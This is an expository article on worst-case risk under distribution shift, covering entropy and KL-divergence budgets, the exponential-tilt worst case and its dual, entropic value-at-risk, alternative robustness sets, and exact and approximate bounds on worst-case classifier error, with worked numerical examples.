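High-dimensional data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, so the choice of coordinates matters. In the unit square, the uniform distribution on a strip of length 1 and width ε has entropy log ε. This is −4.6 for ε = 0.01 and −9.2 for ε = 0.0001, and it tends to minus infinity as the strip narrows to a line segment. In d dimensions, data within about ε of a k-dimensional surface have an entropy shortfall of roughly (d−k) log(1/ε).

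Suppose the 784-pixel images vary in only 20 independent ways and otherwise stay within 0.01 of a smooth surface. Their shortfall is then about 764 × 4.6, or 3,500 nats. A budget below this excludes the images. A budget above it admits a uniform distribution on any set that fills at least e^(−3500) of the volume, and any realistic classifier's error set is at least that large. The uniform distribution over pixel values, at the centre of the ball, is no more useful, because its draws look like television static. For very large datasets, Loukas and colleagues suggest taking the domain to be the set of all natural objects. In raw pixel coordinates this set may well have zero volume, which would make H(u) minus infinity and the floor meaningless.

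Dividing the space into bins avoids an infinite entropy shortfall. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a distribution spread evenly along one row has entropy log 100, compared with log 10,000 for the uniform distribution, so its shortfall is 4.6 nats. But a floor on the discrete entropy does not restrict how test data are spread within each cell, so the worst distribution can move all of a cell's mass onto any errors the cell contains. If a classifier's errors fill 1% of every cell, its uniform risk is 1% but its worst-case risk is 100% at any budget, even zero. Ruling this out requires assuming that data are close to uniform within cells, which is again an assumption about coordinates. The number of cells is also a problem, since 100 divisions per axis in ten dimensions give 10^20 cells.

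A learned embedding, the list of numbers that a trained network computes from each input, moves the calculation to a space with fewer dimensions. In their experiments on real data, Loukas and colleagues fit densities to the embeddings of pretrained networks. Using volume in this space to measure diversity assumes that equal volumes matter equally for the task and that inputs with the same embedding are interchangeable. A different network would give a different uniform distribution. Loukas and colleagues also try compressing the embeddings, either to 256 dimensions with PCA, a linear method, or to 8 or 64 with UMAP, a non-linear one. They choose between these options by validation loss, so in effect performance on the validation data helps determine what counts as uniform. They say that the choice of embedding needs more work.

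The remaining option is to name a reference distribution p and require D(q‖p) ≤ γ, instead of relying on uniformity. This constraint doesn't depend on coordinates and works on a surface of any dimension, provided that p is supported on that surface. But it assumes that p gives positive probability to everything that could occur. *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance* (Feng and Schlögl, 2019) illustrates the problem with credit ratings. Its reference model gives an institution a 25% chance of being rated A+ next month, a 50% chance of A− and a 25% chance of BBB+. Moving five percentage points from A+ to BBB+ uses 0.01 nats of the budget. Moving them one step further, to BBB, would take an infinite budget because the reference model gives BBB zero probability.

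Feng and Schlögl prefer the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both how much mass moves and how far. If adjacent ratings are 1 apart, the two shifts have distances of 0.15 and 0.20. This handles reference distributions on a thin surface much better, but the user has to specify the distance between any two inputs. That is easy for credit ratings, but for photographs it raises much the same questions as choosing an embedding.

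### Entropy as a measure of diversity

There is a reasonable case for using entropy once the coordinates are fixed. The effective volume of q, e^(H(q)), is the volume of a region on which a uniform distribution would have the same entropy as q. Entropy is largest for the uniform distribution, and pooling several sources never gives less than their average entropy. It can also be computed without labels or a classifier.

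Entropy does not depend on where the mass lies. A uniform distribution on the left half of an interval and one on every other of a thousand equal strips both fall short of the maximum entropy by log 2, so an entropy floor admits both or neither. Most people would call the striped distribution more diverse, since it reaches every part of the interval. But if a classifier's errors form one solid block on the right, the striped distribution is a much milder test of its robustness than a uniform distribution on the right half would be.

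The empirical support for focusing on entropy is weaker than it may appear. Loukas and colleagues justify that focus partly by citing Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, as finding that higher entropy in training and test data strongly predicts generalisation to new distributions. That study trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three collections of datasets and looked for measurements that would predict each classifier's error on a kind of image it had not seen in training. One of the best was an entropy, which had a rank correlation of 0.734 with that error, compared with 0.712 for the classifier's error on held-out images of the kinds it was trained on.

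But this is the entropy of the classifier's output, the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels, averaged over the new images. It measures how unsure the classifier is, so a classifier that is certain about every input has an output entropy of zero however varied the images are. The direction also differs, because higher output entropy was a sign of worse generalisation. In an example with rotated handwritten digits, Vedantam and colleagues trained classifiers on rotations between 30 and 75 degrees. The classifiers made more confident predictions, with lower entropy, on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones, and they also generalised better at 15 degrees. In two of the three collections, the error on familiar images predicted generalisation better than output entropy did. These results are not evidence for or against entropy as a measure of how diverse inputs are.

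A later test by Loukas and colleagues does involve the entropy of inputs. On artificial classification tasks in the unit square, they built adversarial test sets by starting with the points that a model mislabelled and adding, one at a time, the point that raised entropy most. The number of training examples needed for low error on these sets rose sharply with γ. Some increase is unavoidable, because a larger budget admits every distribution that a smaller one does. The experiment shows how fast the worst case deteriorates as γ grows, but not whether naturally occurring test sets with high entropy are easier than those with low entropy.

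An entropy floor cannot describe one of the shifts in their real datasets. PovertyMap is a benchmark that tests models on countries absent from the training data. According to the fitted densities, a large fraction of the new images lay outside the domain of the training images. If X covers only the training domain, these images are outside Q_γ however large the budget.

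## The worst-case distribution for a general loss

With a graded loss such as log loss, a test distribution can do harm by moving mass from moderately costly inputs to very costly ones, and not only from right answers to wrong ones. Let ℓ(x) be a fixed model's loss at the input x, let p be any reference distribution, and let E_q[ℓ] denote the average loss under q. The problem is then to

maximise E_q[ℓ] over all q with D(q‖p) ≤ γ.

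If labels are noisy, ℓ(x) is the average loss over the labels that occur at x, as in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2024). Using the loss on each individual label would allow the worst case to change the distribution of labels at each x as well as the distribution of inputs, which is no longer covariate shift.

### Deriving the exponential tilt

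Suppose first that the loss is bounded and not constant. Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make the problem easier by working with the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The average loss becomes E_p[wℓ] and the divergence becomes E_p[w log w]. The average loss is linear in w and the divergence is convex in w, so the method of Lagrange multipliers applies. With a multiplier λ for the budget and a multiplier ν for the condition that q integrates to 1, the Lagrangian is

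E_p[wℓ] − λ( E_p[w log w] − γ ) + ν( E_p[w] − 1 ).

At the maximum, a small change in w at any one input makes no difference, so the derivative vanishes at every x:

ℓ(x) − λ( log w(x) + 1 ) + ν = 0.

Hence log w(x) equals ℓ(x)/λ plus a constant. Put η = 1/λ, and choose the constant so that the density integrates to 1. The result is the exponential tilt of p,

q_η(x) = p(x) exp(ηℓ(x)) / E_p[exp(ηℓ)].

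If one input's loss is one unit higher than another's, the worst-case distribution multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^η. Inputs with equal losses keep their relative probabilities.

The budget determines η. Let ψ(η) = log E_p[exp(ηℓ)]. Differentiating shows that ψ′(η) is the average loss under q_η and that ψ″(η) is the variance of the loss under q_η. The divergence of the tilt from the reference is

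D(q_η‖p) = ηψ′(η) − ψ(η),

and its derivative is ηψ″(η), which is positive for η > 0. The divergence therefore rises steadily from zero as η grows, and a simple numerical search finds the η at which it equals γ.

For example, three equally likely outcomes with losses 0, 1 and 2 have a mean loss of 1. For η = 1, the tilt multiplies their probabilities by 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Rescaling gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, which raise the mean loss to 1.575. Since ψ(1) = log(11.107/3) = 1.309, the divergence is 1.575 − 1.309 = 0.266 nats. No distribution within 0.266 nats of the reference has a higher mean loss.

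The Lagrangian yields only a candidate, but a short identity proves that it is the maximum. Split log(q/p) into log(q/q_η) + log(q_η/p) and average under q:

D(q‖p) = D(q‖q_η) + η E_q[ℓ] − ψ(η).

Solving for the average loss gives

E_q[ℓ] = ( D(q‖p) + ψ(η) − D(q‖q_η) ) / η ≤ ( γ + ψ(η) ) / η

for every q within the budget and every η > 0. If η is the value at which the tilt uses exactly the budget, then q_η reaches the bound. By Gibbs' inequality, no other distribution does.

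For zero-one loss, exp(ηℓ) equals e^η on the error set E and 1 elsewhere. The tilt thus multiplies p by one constant on E and by another off it, which for a uniform reference is the piecewise-uniform density. If r = p(E), the mass on E becomes

m = r e^η / (1 − r + r e^η).

In the earlier example, with r = 0.01 and m = 0.3, this gives e^η = 42.4, the ratio of the density on E to the density off E. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) solves the opposite problem of making an event as unlikely as the budget permits. Its solution multiplies the reference by exp(−1/λ) on the event and renormalises.

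### The dual problem

The bound above holds for every η, so its smallest value is the tightest. In terms of λ = 1/η, the worst-case risk is

R(γ) = min over λ > 0 of λγ + λ log E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)].

This is the dual problem, which replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one positive number and requires only averages under p. In the three-outcome example with γ = 0.266, the expression equals 1.655 at λ = 0.5, 1.575 at λ = 1 and 1.696 at λ = 2. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, but a poor choice makes it looser. The best λ is the rate at which the worst-case mean loss grows with the budget. At λ = 1, an extra 0.01 nats adds about 0.01 to that loss.

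Hu and Hong use the dual to turn robust training into a single minimisation over the model's parameters and λ. This problem is convex if the loss is convex in the parameters. On a finite training sample, the worst-case distribution has softmax weights, proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). Estimating the dual from a sample needs care because a few large losses can dominate the average of exp(ℓ/λ). For a fixed λ, the estimate is too low on average because the logarithm is concave.

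The same identity leads to a well-known formula for KL divergence. Write f for ηℓ and drop the term D(q‖q_η), which is never negative:

D(q‖p) ≥ E_q[f] − log E_p[exp(f)] for every bounded function f.

The right-hand side can be made arbitrarily close to D(q‖p) by choosing f to approximate log(q/p), so for fixed q, D(q‖p) is the supremum of the right-hand side over f. Kuhn and colleagues credit this formula to Donsker and Varadhan (1983). They prove it from a similar formula, which has E_p[exp(f) − 1] in place of the logarithm, by choosing the best constant to add to f. The worst-case problem instead fixes the function and varies q.

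Financial mathematics arrived at the dual by another route. In *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012), Ahmadi-Javid starts from the Chernoff inequality, which bounds the probability of a large loss:

p(ℓ ≥ a) ≤ E_p[exp(tℓ)] / exp(ta) for every t > 0.

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability α and solving for a gives a = (ψ(t) − log α)/t. Minimizing this over t gives the entropic value-at-risk at level α. With t = 1/λ and γ = −log α, this minimization is the dual, so α = 0.05 corresponds to a budget of 3.0 nats. Under the reference distribution, the loss therefore reaches the worst-case mean for that budget at most 5% of the time.

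Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk, two more familiar risk measures, are smaller than the entropic value-at-risk. Value-at-risk is the loss that the worst 5% of cases exceed, and conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in those cases. For a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1, they are 0.95 and 0.975, while the entropic value-at-risk is 0.982.

### The likeliest way to reach a high average loss

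Suppose we fix the average loss at some value b instead of fixing the budget, and ask which distribution with that average is closest to p. Choose η so that q_η has average loss b. For any other q with the same average, the identity becomes

D(q‖p) = D(q‖q_η) + D(q_η‖p).

This is the Pythagorean identity again, and it shows that q_η is the unique minimiser. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) call the two problems inverses of each other because the objective of one is the constraint of the other.

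For a uniform reference, the tilt is therefore the highest-entropy distribution with a given average loss, as in Jaynes's example of the impurity atom. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) uses the same fact with an exponential reference density, proportional to exp(−θx). Among densities with a fixed mean on an interval, the one closest to this reference is also exponential, but with a different rate. If the mean is the midpoint of the interval, the rate is zero and the density is uniform.

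Sanov's theorem, a result about independent sampling, gives this minimum a meaning in terms of probability. Draw n outcomes independently from p, where p has finitely many possible outcomes. For a suitable set of distributions, the probability that the observed frequencies fall in the set is roughly

exp( −n · min D(q‖p) ),

where the minimum runs over the set and the omitted factor changes only polynomially with n. Frequencies far from the minimiser are exponentially less likely than frequencies near it. If the sample's average loss turns out to be at least b, for some b above the mean, the frequencies are therefore very probably close to q_η.

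In the three-outcome example, 1,000 draws have an average loss of 1.575 if the losses 0, 1 and 2 occur 90, 245 and 665 times, which matches the tilt. Counts of 125, 175 and 700 give the same average, but their divergence from the reference is 0.284 nats instead of 0.266. Multiplied by 1,000, this difference makes the first set of counts more than 60 million times as likely as the second.

Sanov's theorem is a good reason to regard the tilt as the least surprising bad sample, but a weaker reason to expect the tilt in deployment. Patients at a new hospital differ from those at the old one because of where they live and who refers them, not because of an improbable run of draws from the old population. The theorem gives no probability for that kind of shift.

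### Small budgets

When γ is small, the worst case depends mainly on the mean and variance of the loss. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives this by expanding ψ around zero. Let μ be the mean loss under p, V its variance and κ its third central moment, which measures skewness. Then

ψ(η) = μη + Vη²/2 + κη³/6 + …

Substituting this into the formulas for the divergence and the mean loss gives

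γ = Vη²/2 + κη³/3 + … and R(γ) = μ + Vη + κη²/2 + …

To leading order, η = √(2γ/V), and hence R(γ) ≈ μ + √(2γV). Keeping the next term gives

R(γ) = μ + √(2γV) + κγ/(3V) + terms of order γ^(3/2).

In the three-outcome example, the variance is 2/3, so the leading approximation is 1 + √(2 × 0.266 × 2/3) = 1.596. The exact value is 1.575. The skewness correction is zero because the losses are symmetric around their mean.

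The correction matters more for a skewed loss. Suppose the probability a model gives to the correct label is uniform between 0 and 1. The log loss then has an exponential distribution with mean 1, variance 1 and third central moment 2, and the exact worst-case mean M solves M − 1 − log M = γ. With a budget of 0.1, M is 1.516. The leading approximation gives 1.447, and adding the skewness term gives 1.514. For a normally distributed loss, the leading approximation is exact at every budget, because the tilt shifts the mean by √(2γV) and leaves the variance unchanged.

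Because of the square root, even a small budget raises the worst-case risk noticeably. In the three-outcome example, 0.01 nats adds about 0.115 to the mean loss, and quadrupling the budget only doubles the increase. The variance term can also change which model is preferable. A model with a constant loss of 1.1 has a higher average loss than the one with losses of 0, 1 and 2, but a lower worst-case risk once γ exceeds about 0.0075. This reversal can't happen with zero-one loss, because the error rate determines the variance.

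### Large budgets and unbounded losses

A bounded loss needs separate treatment only when the budget γ is large. Let A be the set of inputs with the maximal loss, and suppose p(A) > 0. The distribution p conditioned on A has divergence −log p(A) from p. If γ ≥ −log p(A), this conditional distribution is within the budget, so the worst-case risk equals the maximal loss. The minimum in the dual is then at the limit λ = 0.

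In the three-outcome example, the worst-case risk reaches its maximum at γ = log 3 = 1.099. The KL ball also needs this budget to contain every distribution on the three outcomes, because the largest possible divergence from p on a finite set is log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) proves this formula. The two thresholds differ when the losses are 0, 2 and 2, because the worst-case risk then reaches its maximum at log 1.5 = 0.405, while the ball still needs a budget of log 3 to contain every distribution.

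If p(A) is zero, the worst-case mean can approach the maximum loss but cannot reach it with any finite budget. When the loss is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the worst-case mean is about 1 − exp(−γ − 1) for larger budgets γ.

Unbounded losses are a more serious problem because the tilt may not exist. It exists only if the loss has an exponential moment, meaning that E_p[exp(ηℓ)] is finite for some η > 0. Hu and Hong, and also Breuer and Csiszár, prove that without an exponential moment, the worst-case risk is infinite for every positive budget.

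The reason is that moving a little mass far into the tail adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. Suppose the probability that the loss exceeds t is t⁻³ for all t ≥ 1, so the mean loss is 1.5. Losses above one million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this probability to one in a thousand, without otherwise changing p, uses 0.034 nats and lifts the mean loss above 1,000. Moving a smaller mass beyond a larger threshold can raise the mean further while using less divergence.

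Replacing KL divergence with another measure may not help. Hu and Hong show that total variation, Hellinger distance and several others have the same defect, because a small KL divergence makes these distances small too, so their balls contain KL balls. One remedy they propose is to limit the density ratio as well. For log loss, a simpler remedy is to stop the model from giving any label a probability near zero. If every label gets at least 0.001, the loss cannot exceed 6.91.

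In an intermediate case, the worst-case risk is finite but no distribution attains it. Suppose the loss is x and the reference density p is proportional to exp(−x)/x³ for x ≥ 1, with mean 1.354. Then E_p[exp(ηx)] is finite only for η ≤ 1. At η = 1, the tilted distribution has density 2/x³, mean 2 and a KL divergence from p of 0.483 nats. Because η cannot exceed 1, no tilt uses all of a larger budget.

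For γ = 1, the identity with η = 1 shows that the mean loss is at most γ + ψ(1) = 1 + 1.517 = 2.517. Only q₁ could reach this bound, but its mean is 2, so no distribution attains it. Distributions that come close to the bound look almost like q₁, except for a tiny mass very far out that supplies the missing 0.517. Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, prove that near-worst distributions always cluster around a single distribution, as they do here around q₁. They also show that, for KL divergence and many related measures, a worst case exists below a critical budget, which may be infinite, and does not exist above it. In this example the critical budget is 0.483.

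### Other robustness sets

The exponential shape comes from KL divergence, and a different robustness set gives a different worst case. However, Gui and colleagues prove that for a broad class of sets, including density caps and balls defined by KL and similar divergences, the worst-case density ratio can be taken to rise with the loss.

Suppose the set contains every q whose density is at most b times that of p. The worst-case distribution has density b times that of p on the highest-loss inputs, up to a total probability of 1, and zero elsewhere. Ties aside, it is p conditioned on the fraction 1/b of inputs with the highest loss, so the worst-case risk is the conditional value-at-risk at level 1/b. Gui and colleagues also treat a lower limit a on the density ratio q/p, as is common in sensitivity analysis. The worst-case ratio is then a below a threshold loss and b above it. With limits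 of 0.5 and 2 in the three-outcome example, the probabilities become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the mean loss is 1.5.

Breuer and Csiszár object that a pure cap admits conditional distributions so unlike p that they are hardly plausible as errors in estimating it. The objection is fair, but it also applies to a KL ball with γ = log b, which contains every distribution that meets the cap because the average of log(q/p) cannot exceed log b. A KL ball can exclude the implausible distributions only if its budget is less than log b.

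Reversing the arguments gives the set D(p‖q) ≤ γ. A similar Lagrangian calculation shows that the worst density is proportional to p(x)/(ν − ℓ(x)), where ν is a constant above the largest loss. Kuhn and colleagues explain that if p is the empirical distribution of a sample from finitely many possible outcomes, the set contains exactly those distributions under which the sample has at least a certain likelihood. The set therefore suits uncertainty about which population produced the data, rather than about a shift in the population after the data were collected. They also report, again based on Sanov's theorem, that in large samples this set gives the least conservative upper bound on expected loss whose probability of failure falls exponentially at a chosen rate.

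Reversed KL and Wasserstein balls also allow mass where p has none. A Wasserstein ball limits the total of mass times distance moved. The table compares the four sets on the three-outcome example, with each set sized to give a worst-case mean of 1.575. The last column adds a fourth outcome with loss 10 and zero probability under the reference. For the Wasserstein ball, the outcomes are spaced one unit apart on a line.

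| Robustness set | Size | Worst-case probabilities of losses 0, 1, 2 | Worst-case mean with the fourth outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | 0.266 nats | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 1.575 |
| Cap on density ratio | 1.73 | 0, 0.425, 0.575 | 1.575 |
| Reversed KL ball | 0.291 nats | 0.114, 0.196, 0.690 | 3.30 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.575 units | Not unique | 4.76 |

The KL ball and the density cap ignore the new outcome. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, call this a blind spot and consider it decisive for safety, since a system that has never encountered a disaster may assign it zero probability. In a numerical test, they raised the loss of a zero-probability disaster from 50 to 1,000. The entropic value-at-risk did not change, while the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of fixed radius rose by 807.5, or 85% of the increase in the loss.

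A Wasserstein ball isn't always safer, however, because a single steep rise in the loss can determine the whole bound. Ganguly and Křetínský show that for small radii, the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus the radius times the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance, as long as that rise starts from a point where the reference has mass. The reversed KL ball has a different weakness: it ignores distance, so it treats every zero-probability outcome as equally reachable. The appropriate set depends on whether the reference covers everything that might happen and, if it doesn't, whether the user can say how far away the missing outcomes are.

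The set sometimes affects only the guarantee and not the choice of model. In *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis*, Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2026) study linear feedback controllers for systems with random disturbances. They prove that a controller that is optimal in the standard problem remains optimal under KL balls, Wasserstein balls and any other set of independent, zero-mean disturbances with bounded variance. The worst-case disturbance and the guaranteed cost still depend on the set. The optimality result relies on the system being linear and the costs quadratic, and the example with the constant loss of 1.1 shows that it fails in general.

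Every worst case in this section gives more weight to examples where the model's loss is higher, which may be far more pessimistic than a real change of population. Gui and colleagues tested this on wine-quality data. They calibrated prediction intervals on white wines, aiming to cover the true quality score 90% of the time, and applied them to red wines. Uncorrected intervals and intervals based on an estimated density ratio both covered too few red wines. Intervals based on a KL ball, with a radius estimated from the actual shift, covered far more than 90% but were extremely wide. When the researchers kept the KL ball and also assumed that the true density ratio rises wherever the estimated one does, coverage was about 90%, without an excessive increase in width.

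## How large the worst-case error can be

For zero-one loss, the worst-case risk depends only on the budget γ and the uniform risk r. The smallest entropy shortfall that allows a mass of m on the error set E is kl(m‖r), so

R(γ) = the largest m ≤ 1 with kl(m‖r) ≤ γ.

This is the exact worst-case error rate, not just a bound on it.

At m = 1 the binary KL is log(1/r), so R(γ) equals 1 when r ≥ e^(−γ) and is below 1 otherwise.

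Putting a given mass on E uses more of the budget when E is smaller, so R(γ) falls whenever r falls, unless it stays at 1. The classifier with the lowest uniform risk therefore also has the lowest worst-case risk at every budget, though others may tie with it when that risk is 1. Loukas and colleagues call minimising the uniform risk a good surrogate for minimising the worst-case risk, but for zero-one loss it guarantees the minimum.

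### Computing the exact value

No elementary formula gives m in terms of γ and r, but bisection finds it quickly because kl(m‖r) increases from 0 at m = r to log(1/r) at m = 1. If γ ≥ log(1/r), then m = 1. Otherwise, bisection starts with the interval from r to 1 and evaluates kl(m‖r) at the midpoint at each step. If the result exceeds γ, it keeps the lower half of the interval; otherwise, it keeps the upper half.

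For r = 0.01 and γ = 1, the binary KL at the first midpoint, 0.505, is 1.637, which is over budget, so the answer lies below 0.505. At the next midpoint, 0.2575, the KL is 0.623, so the answer lies above 0.2575. At 0.381 the KL is 1.097, which leaves the interval from 0.2575 to 0.381. After twenty steps the interval is less than a millionth wide, around 0.357. The upper end is always a valid bound, so it is safe to stop early and report it.

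Learning theory often uses a different inverse of the same function. For example, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) fixes the first argument, the error rate measured on a sample, and solves for the largest second argument, the error rate in the population. With the fixed argument at 0.01 and a budget of 1 nat, that inverse is 0.654, while the worst-case error is 0.357, so existing code for that inverse would give the wrong worst-case error.

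Both inverses are useful when r itself comes from a sample. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 points drawn uniformly from the domain. By the Chernoff bound, with 95% confidence either r is at most 0.01 or

kl(0.01‖r) ≤ log(20)/10,000 ≈ 0.0003.

Solving for the second argument gives r ≤ 0.0126. Using 0.0126 as the uniform risk and solving for the first argument gives R(1) ≤ 0.378, compared with 0.357 if r were known to be exactly 0.01. Even zero errors on the 10,000 points would only show that r is at most about 0.0003, which allows a worst-case error of 18% at a budget of 1 nat.

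### The bound from Pinsker's inequality

Theorem 3.2 of Loukas and colleagues gives two upper bounds on R(γ) and takes the smaller. One of them is

R(γ) ≤ r + √(γ/2).

The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which for two yes-or-no variables is kl(m‖r) ≥ 2(m−r)². To prove this, treat kl(m‖r) as a function of m. The function and its slope are both zero at m = r, and its second derivative is 1/(m(1−m)). Since m(1−m) is never more than 1/4, the second derivative is at least 4. Integrating twice from r gives kl(m‖r) ≥ 4(m−r)²/2 = 2(m−r)². If kl(m‖r) ≤ γ, then (m−r)² ≤ γ/2, so m ≤ r + √(γ/2).

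The bound correctly shrinks to r as the budget goes to zero, but it is loose for accurate classifiers. For small budgets, the worst-case risk is about r + √(2γV), where V = r(1−r) is the variance of the zero-one loss. Pinsker's inequality in effect replaces V with 1/4, its largest possible value. At r = 0.01, V is 0.0099, so for very small budgets the bound overstates the increase in error about fivefold. Loukas and colleagues also point out that the bound never goes below √(γ/2), even for a classifier with no errors.

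*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, also covers a refined form of Pinsker's inequality. A version that suits this problem comes from noticing that 1/(t(1−t)) is at least 1/m for every t between r and m. The same double integration then gives kl(m‖r) ≥ (m−r)²/(2m), and solving for m gives

R(γ) ≤ r + γ + √(γ² + 2γr).

For r = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the exact value is 0.027, this bound is 0.037, and the ordinary Pinsker bound is 0.081. For large budgets, this bound is looser than the ordinary Pinsker bound.

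### The tangent-line bound

The other bound in Theorem 3.2 uses the fact that kl(m‖r) is convex in m, so its graph lies on or above each of its tangent lines. Pick a point α between r and 1. The slope of the graph there is

s = log( α(1−r) / ((1−α)r) ),

and the tangent at α meets the vertical axis at log((1−α)/(1−r)). If m is within the budget, then

γ ≥ kl(m‖r) ≥ log( (1−α)/(1−r) ) + s·m.

The slope is positive because α is larger than r. Dividing by it gives, for every choice of α,

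R(γ) ≤ B(α) = [ γ − log( (1−α)/(1−r) ) ] / log( α(1−r) / ((1−α)r) ).

For r = 0.01 and γ = 1, B(α) is 0.457 at α = 0.1, 0.359 at α = 0.3, 0.366 at α = 0.5 and 0.485 at α = 0.9. A rough guess at α is therefore good enough if it isn't close to either end of its range.

The best α gives the exact worst-case risk. Suppose r < e^(−γ) and let M = R(γ), so that kl(M‖r) = γ. The tangent to the graph at M has height γ there, so it reaches the budget at M and B(M) = M. No other α gives a smaller bound, because every B(α) is an upper bound on M. If r ≥ e^(−γ), every tangent is within the budget at m = 1, so B(α) is never below 1 and approaches 1 as α does. Once α is optimised, the Pinsker bound in Theorem 3.2 is redundant.

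Minimising B(α) over α is equivalent to minimising the dual over its multiplier λ. If an exponential tilt with strength η = 1/λ puts mass α on the error set, then η equals the slope s, and B(α) = (γ + ψ(η))/η, where ψ(η) = log(1 − r + re^η).

### A simpler formula, and the numbers

Setting α = 1/2 in the tangent inequality gives

kl(m‖r) ≥ m log(1/r) − log 2 + (1−m) log( 1/(1−r) ).

The last term is never negative. Dropping it and solving for m gives the simple bound of Loukas and colleagues,

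R(γ) ≤ (γ + log 2) / log(1/r).

Another derivation expands the binary KL and uses the fact that a coin's entropy is at most log 2. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) uses this entropy step to bound the other probability from below. In the present notation, a test distribution with error rate m and an entropy shortfall of at most γ implies

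r ≥ exp( −(γ + log 2)/m ).

A single bad test result therefore gives a lower bound on the uniform risk. If a classifier errs on 25% of a distribution with a shortfall of 1 nat, its uniform risk is at least 0.0011. Solving kl(0.25‖r) = 1 numerically gives a sharper lower bound of 0.0019.

| Uniform risk r | Budget γ (nats) | Exact R(γ) | Pinsker bound | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.305 |
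| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.257 | 0.324 | 0.344 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.689 | 0.807 | 0.735 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.951 | over 1 | over 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.153 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.234 | 0.172 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.357 | 0.717 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.581 | over 1 | 0.585 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.102 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.225 | 0.115 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.221 | 0.708 | 0.245 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.386 | over 1 | 0.390 |

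The simple bound is close to the exact value when the worst-case error is near one half, because a coin's entropy is then close to log 2. It is poor for small budgets. As γ goes to zero, the exact value tends to r, but the bound tends to log 2/log(1/r), which is 0.151 for r = 0.01. At this r, the Pinsker bound is smaller for budgets below about 0.045 nats. At γ = 0.1, both bounds are more than twice the exact value, so bisection is the better way to get an accurate value. The formulas are more useful for seeing how the worst case depends on r and γ.

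### How slowly the guarantee improves

As a classifier becomes more accurate, its worst-case error falls much more slowly than its uniform risk. At γ = 1, cutting uniform risk from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the worst-case error only from 35.7% to 22.1%, and a further cut to 0.0001 lowers it to 15.5%. In the simple bound, r appears only inside a logarithm, so halving the bound requires squaring r.

Putting disproportionate mass on a small error set E uses little of the entropy budget. If E becomes ten times smaller, keeping the same mass on it requires ten times the density there. But entropy depends on the logarithm of the density, so each unit of mass on E uses only log 10 ≈ 2.3 more nats. Keeping 5% of the mass on E therefore uses 0.115 more nats.

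Suppose the user will accept a worst-case error rate of at most 10%. The largest uniform risk that guarantees this is the r that solves kl(0.1‖r) = γ, which is about 6.3% for a budget of 0.01 nats, 1.7% for 0.1 nats and 0.00018% for 1 nat. If the limit is 5% and the budget is 1 nat, r must be below 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too low to confirm with any realistic number of test points.

Operations researchers know this reverse calculation from chance constraints, which require the probability of some failure to stay below a limit. Kuhn and colleagues report that a chance constraint holds for every distribution in a KL ball exactly when it holds for the reference distribution with a stricter limit. That limit is the r just computed.

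Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compared how much different robustness sets tighten a 1% limit on failure probability. They took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each discrepancy measure, they found the normal reference distribution that needed the smallest radius to cover all 25, then calculated how small the failure probability under that reference had to be to keep it below 1% for every distribution within that radius. The required limit was 0.49% with a cap on the density ratio and 0.03% with the χ² distance. They reported a limit of zero for KL divergence, Hellinger distance and total variation.

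The zero reported for KL divergence is probably a rounded value. The radius was 0.19 nats, and if the test distribution is the first argument, solving kl(0.01‖r) = 0.19 gives r of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The practical conclusion is the same, because nobody could verify a probability that small by sampling.

The density cap gives a smaller worst-case error than the KL ball because it limits the probability of every event to a fixed multiple of its reference probability. If no test density exceeds b times the reference, no error rate exceeds b times the reference error rate, so a tenfold cut in errors cuts the worst case tenfold. With b = e, a classifier with r = 0.01 has a worst-case error of 2.7%, and one with r = 0.001 has 0.27%. The KL ball with γ = 1 contains all the distributions that meet this cap, but also others that put far more density on a small set, and these produce the worst-case errors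 of 35.7% and 22.1%. The cap is the better choice if the user has good reason to believe that no small group of inputs will become much more common, but this is a strong assumption that the user has to justify separately. In the example of Heinlein and colleagues, the cap also required a reference distribution with a standard deviation of 2.03, wider than any of the 25 distributions, because a normal density wider than the reference would eventually exceed any multiple of it.

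### The threshold in ten dimensions

A budget of γ = 6.93 nats admits every sub-cube with half the domain's side length in ten dimensions, and it gives a threshold e^(−γ) of 1/1,024. A classifier that errs on 0.1% of the domain is just above this threshold, so its errors could fill an entire sub-cube.

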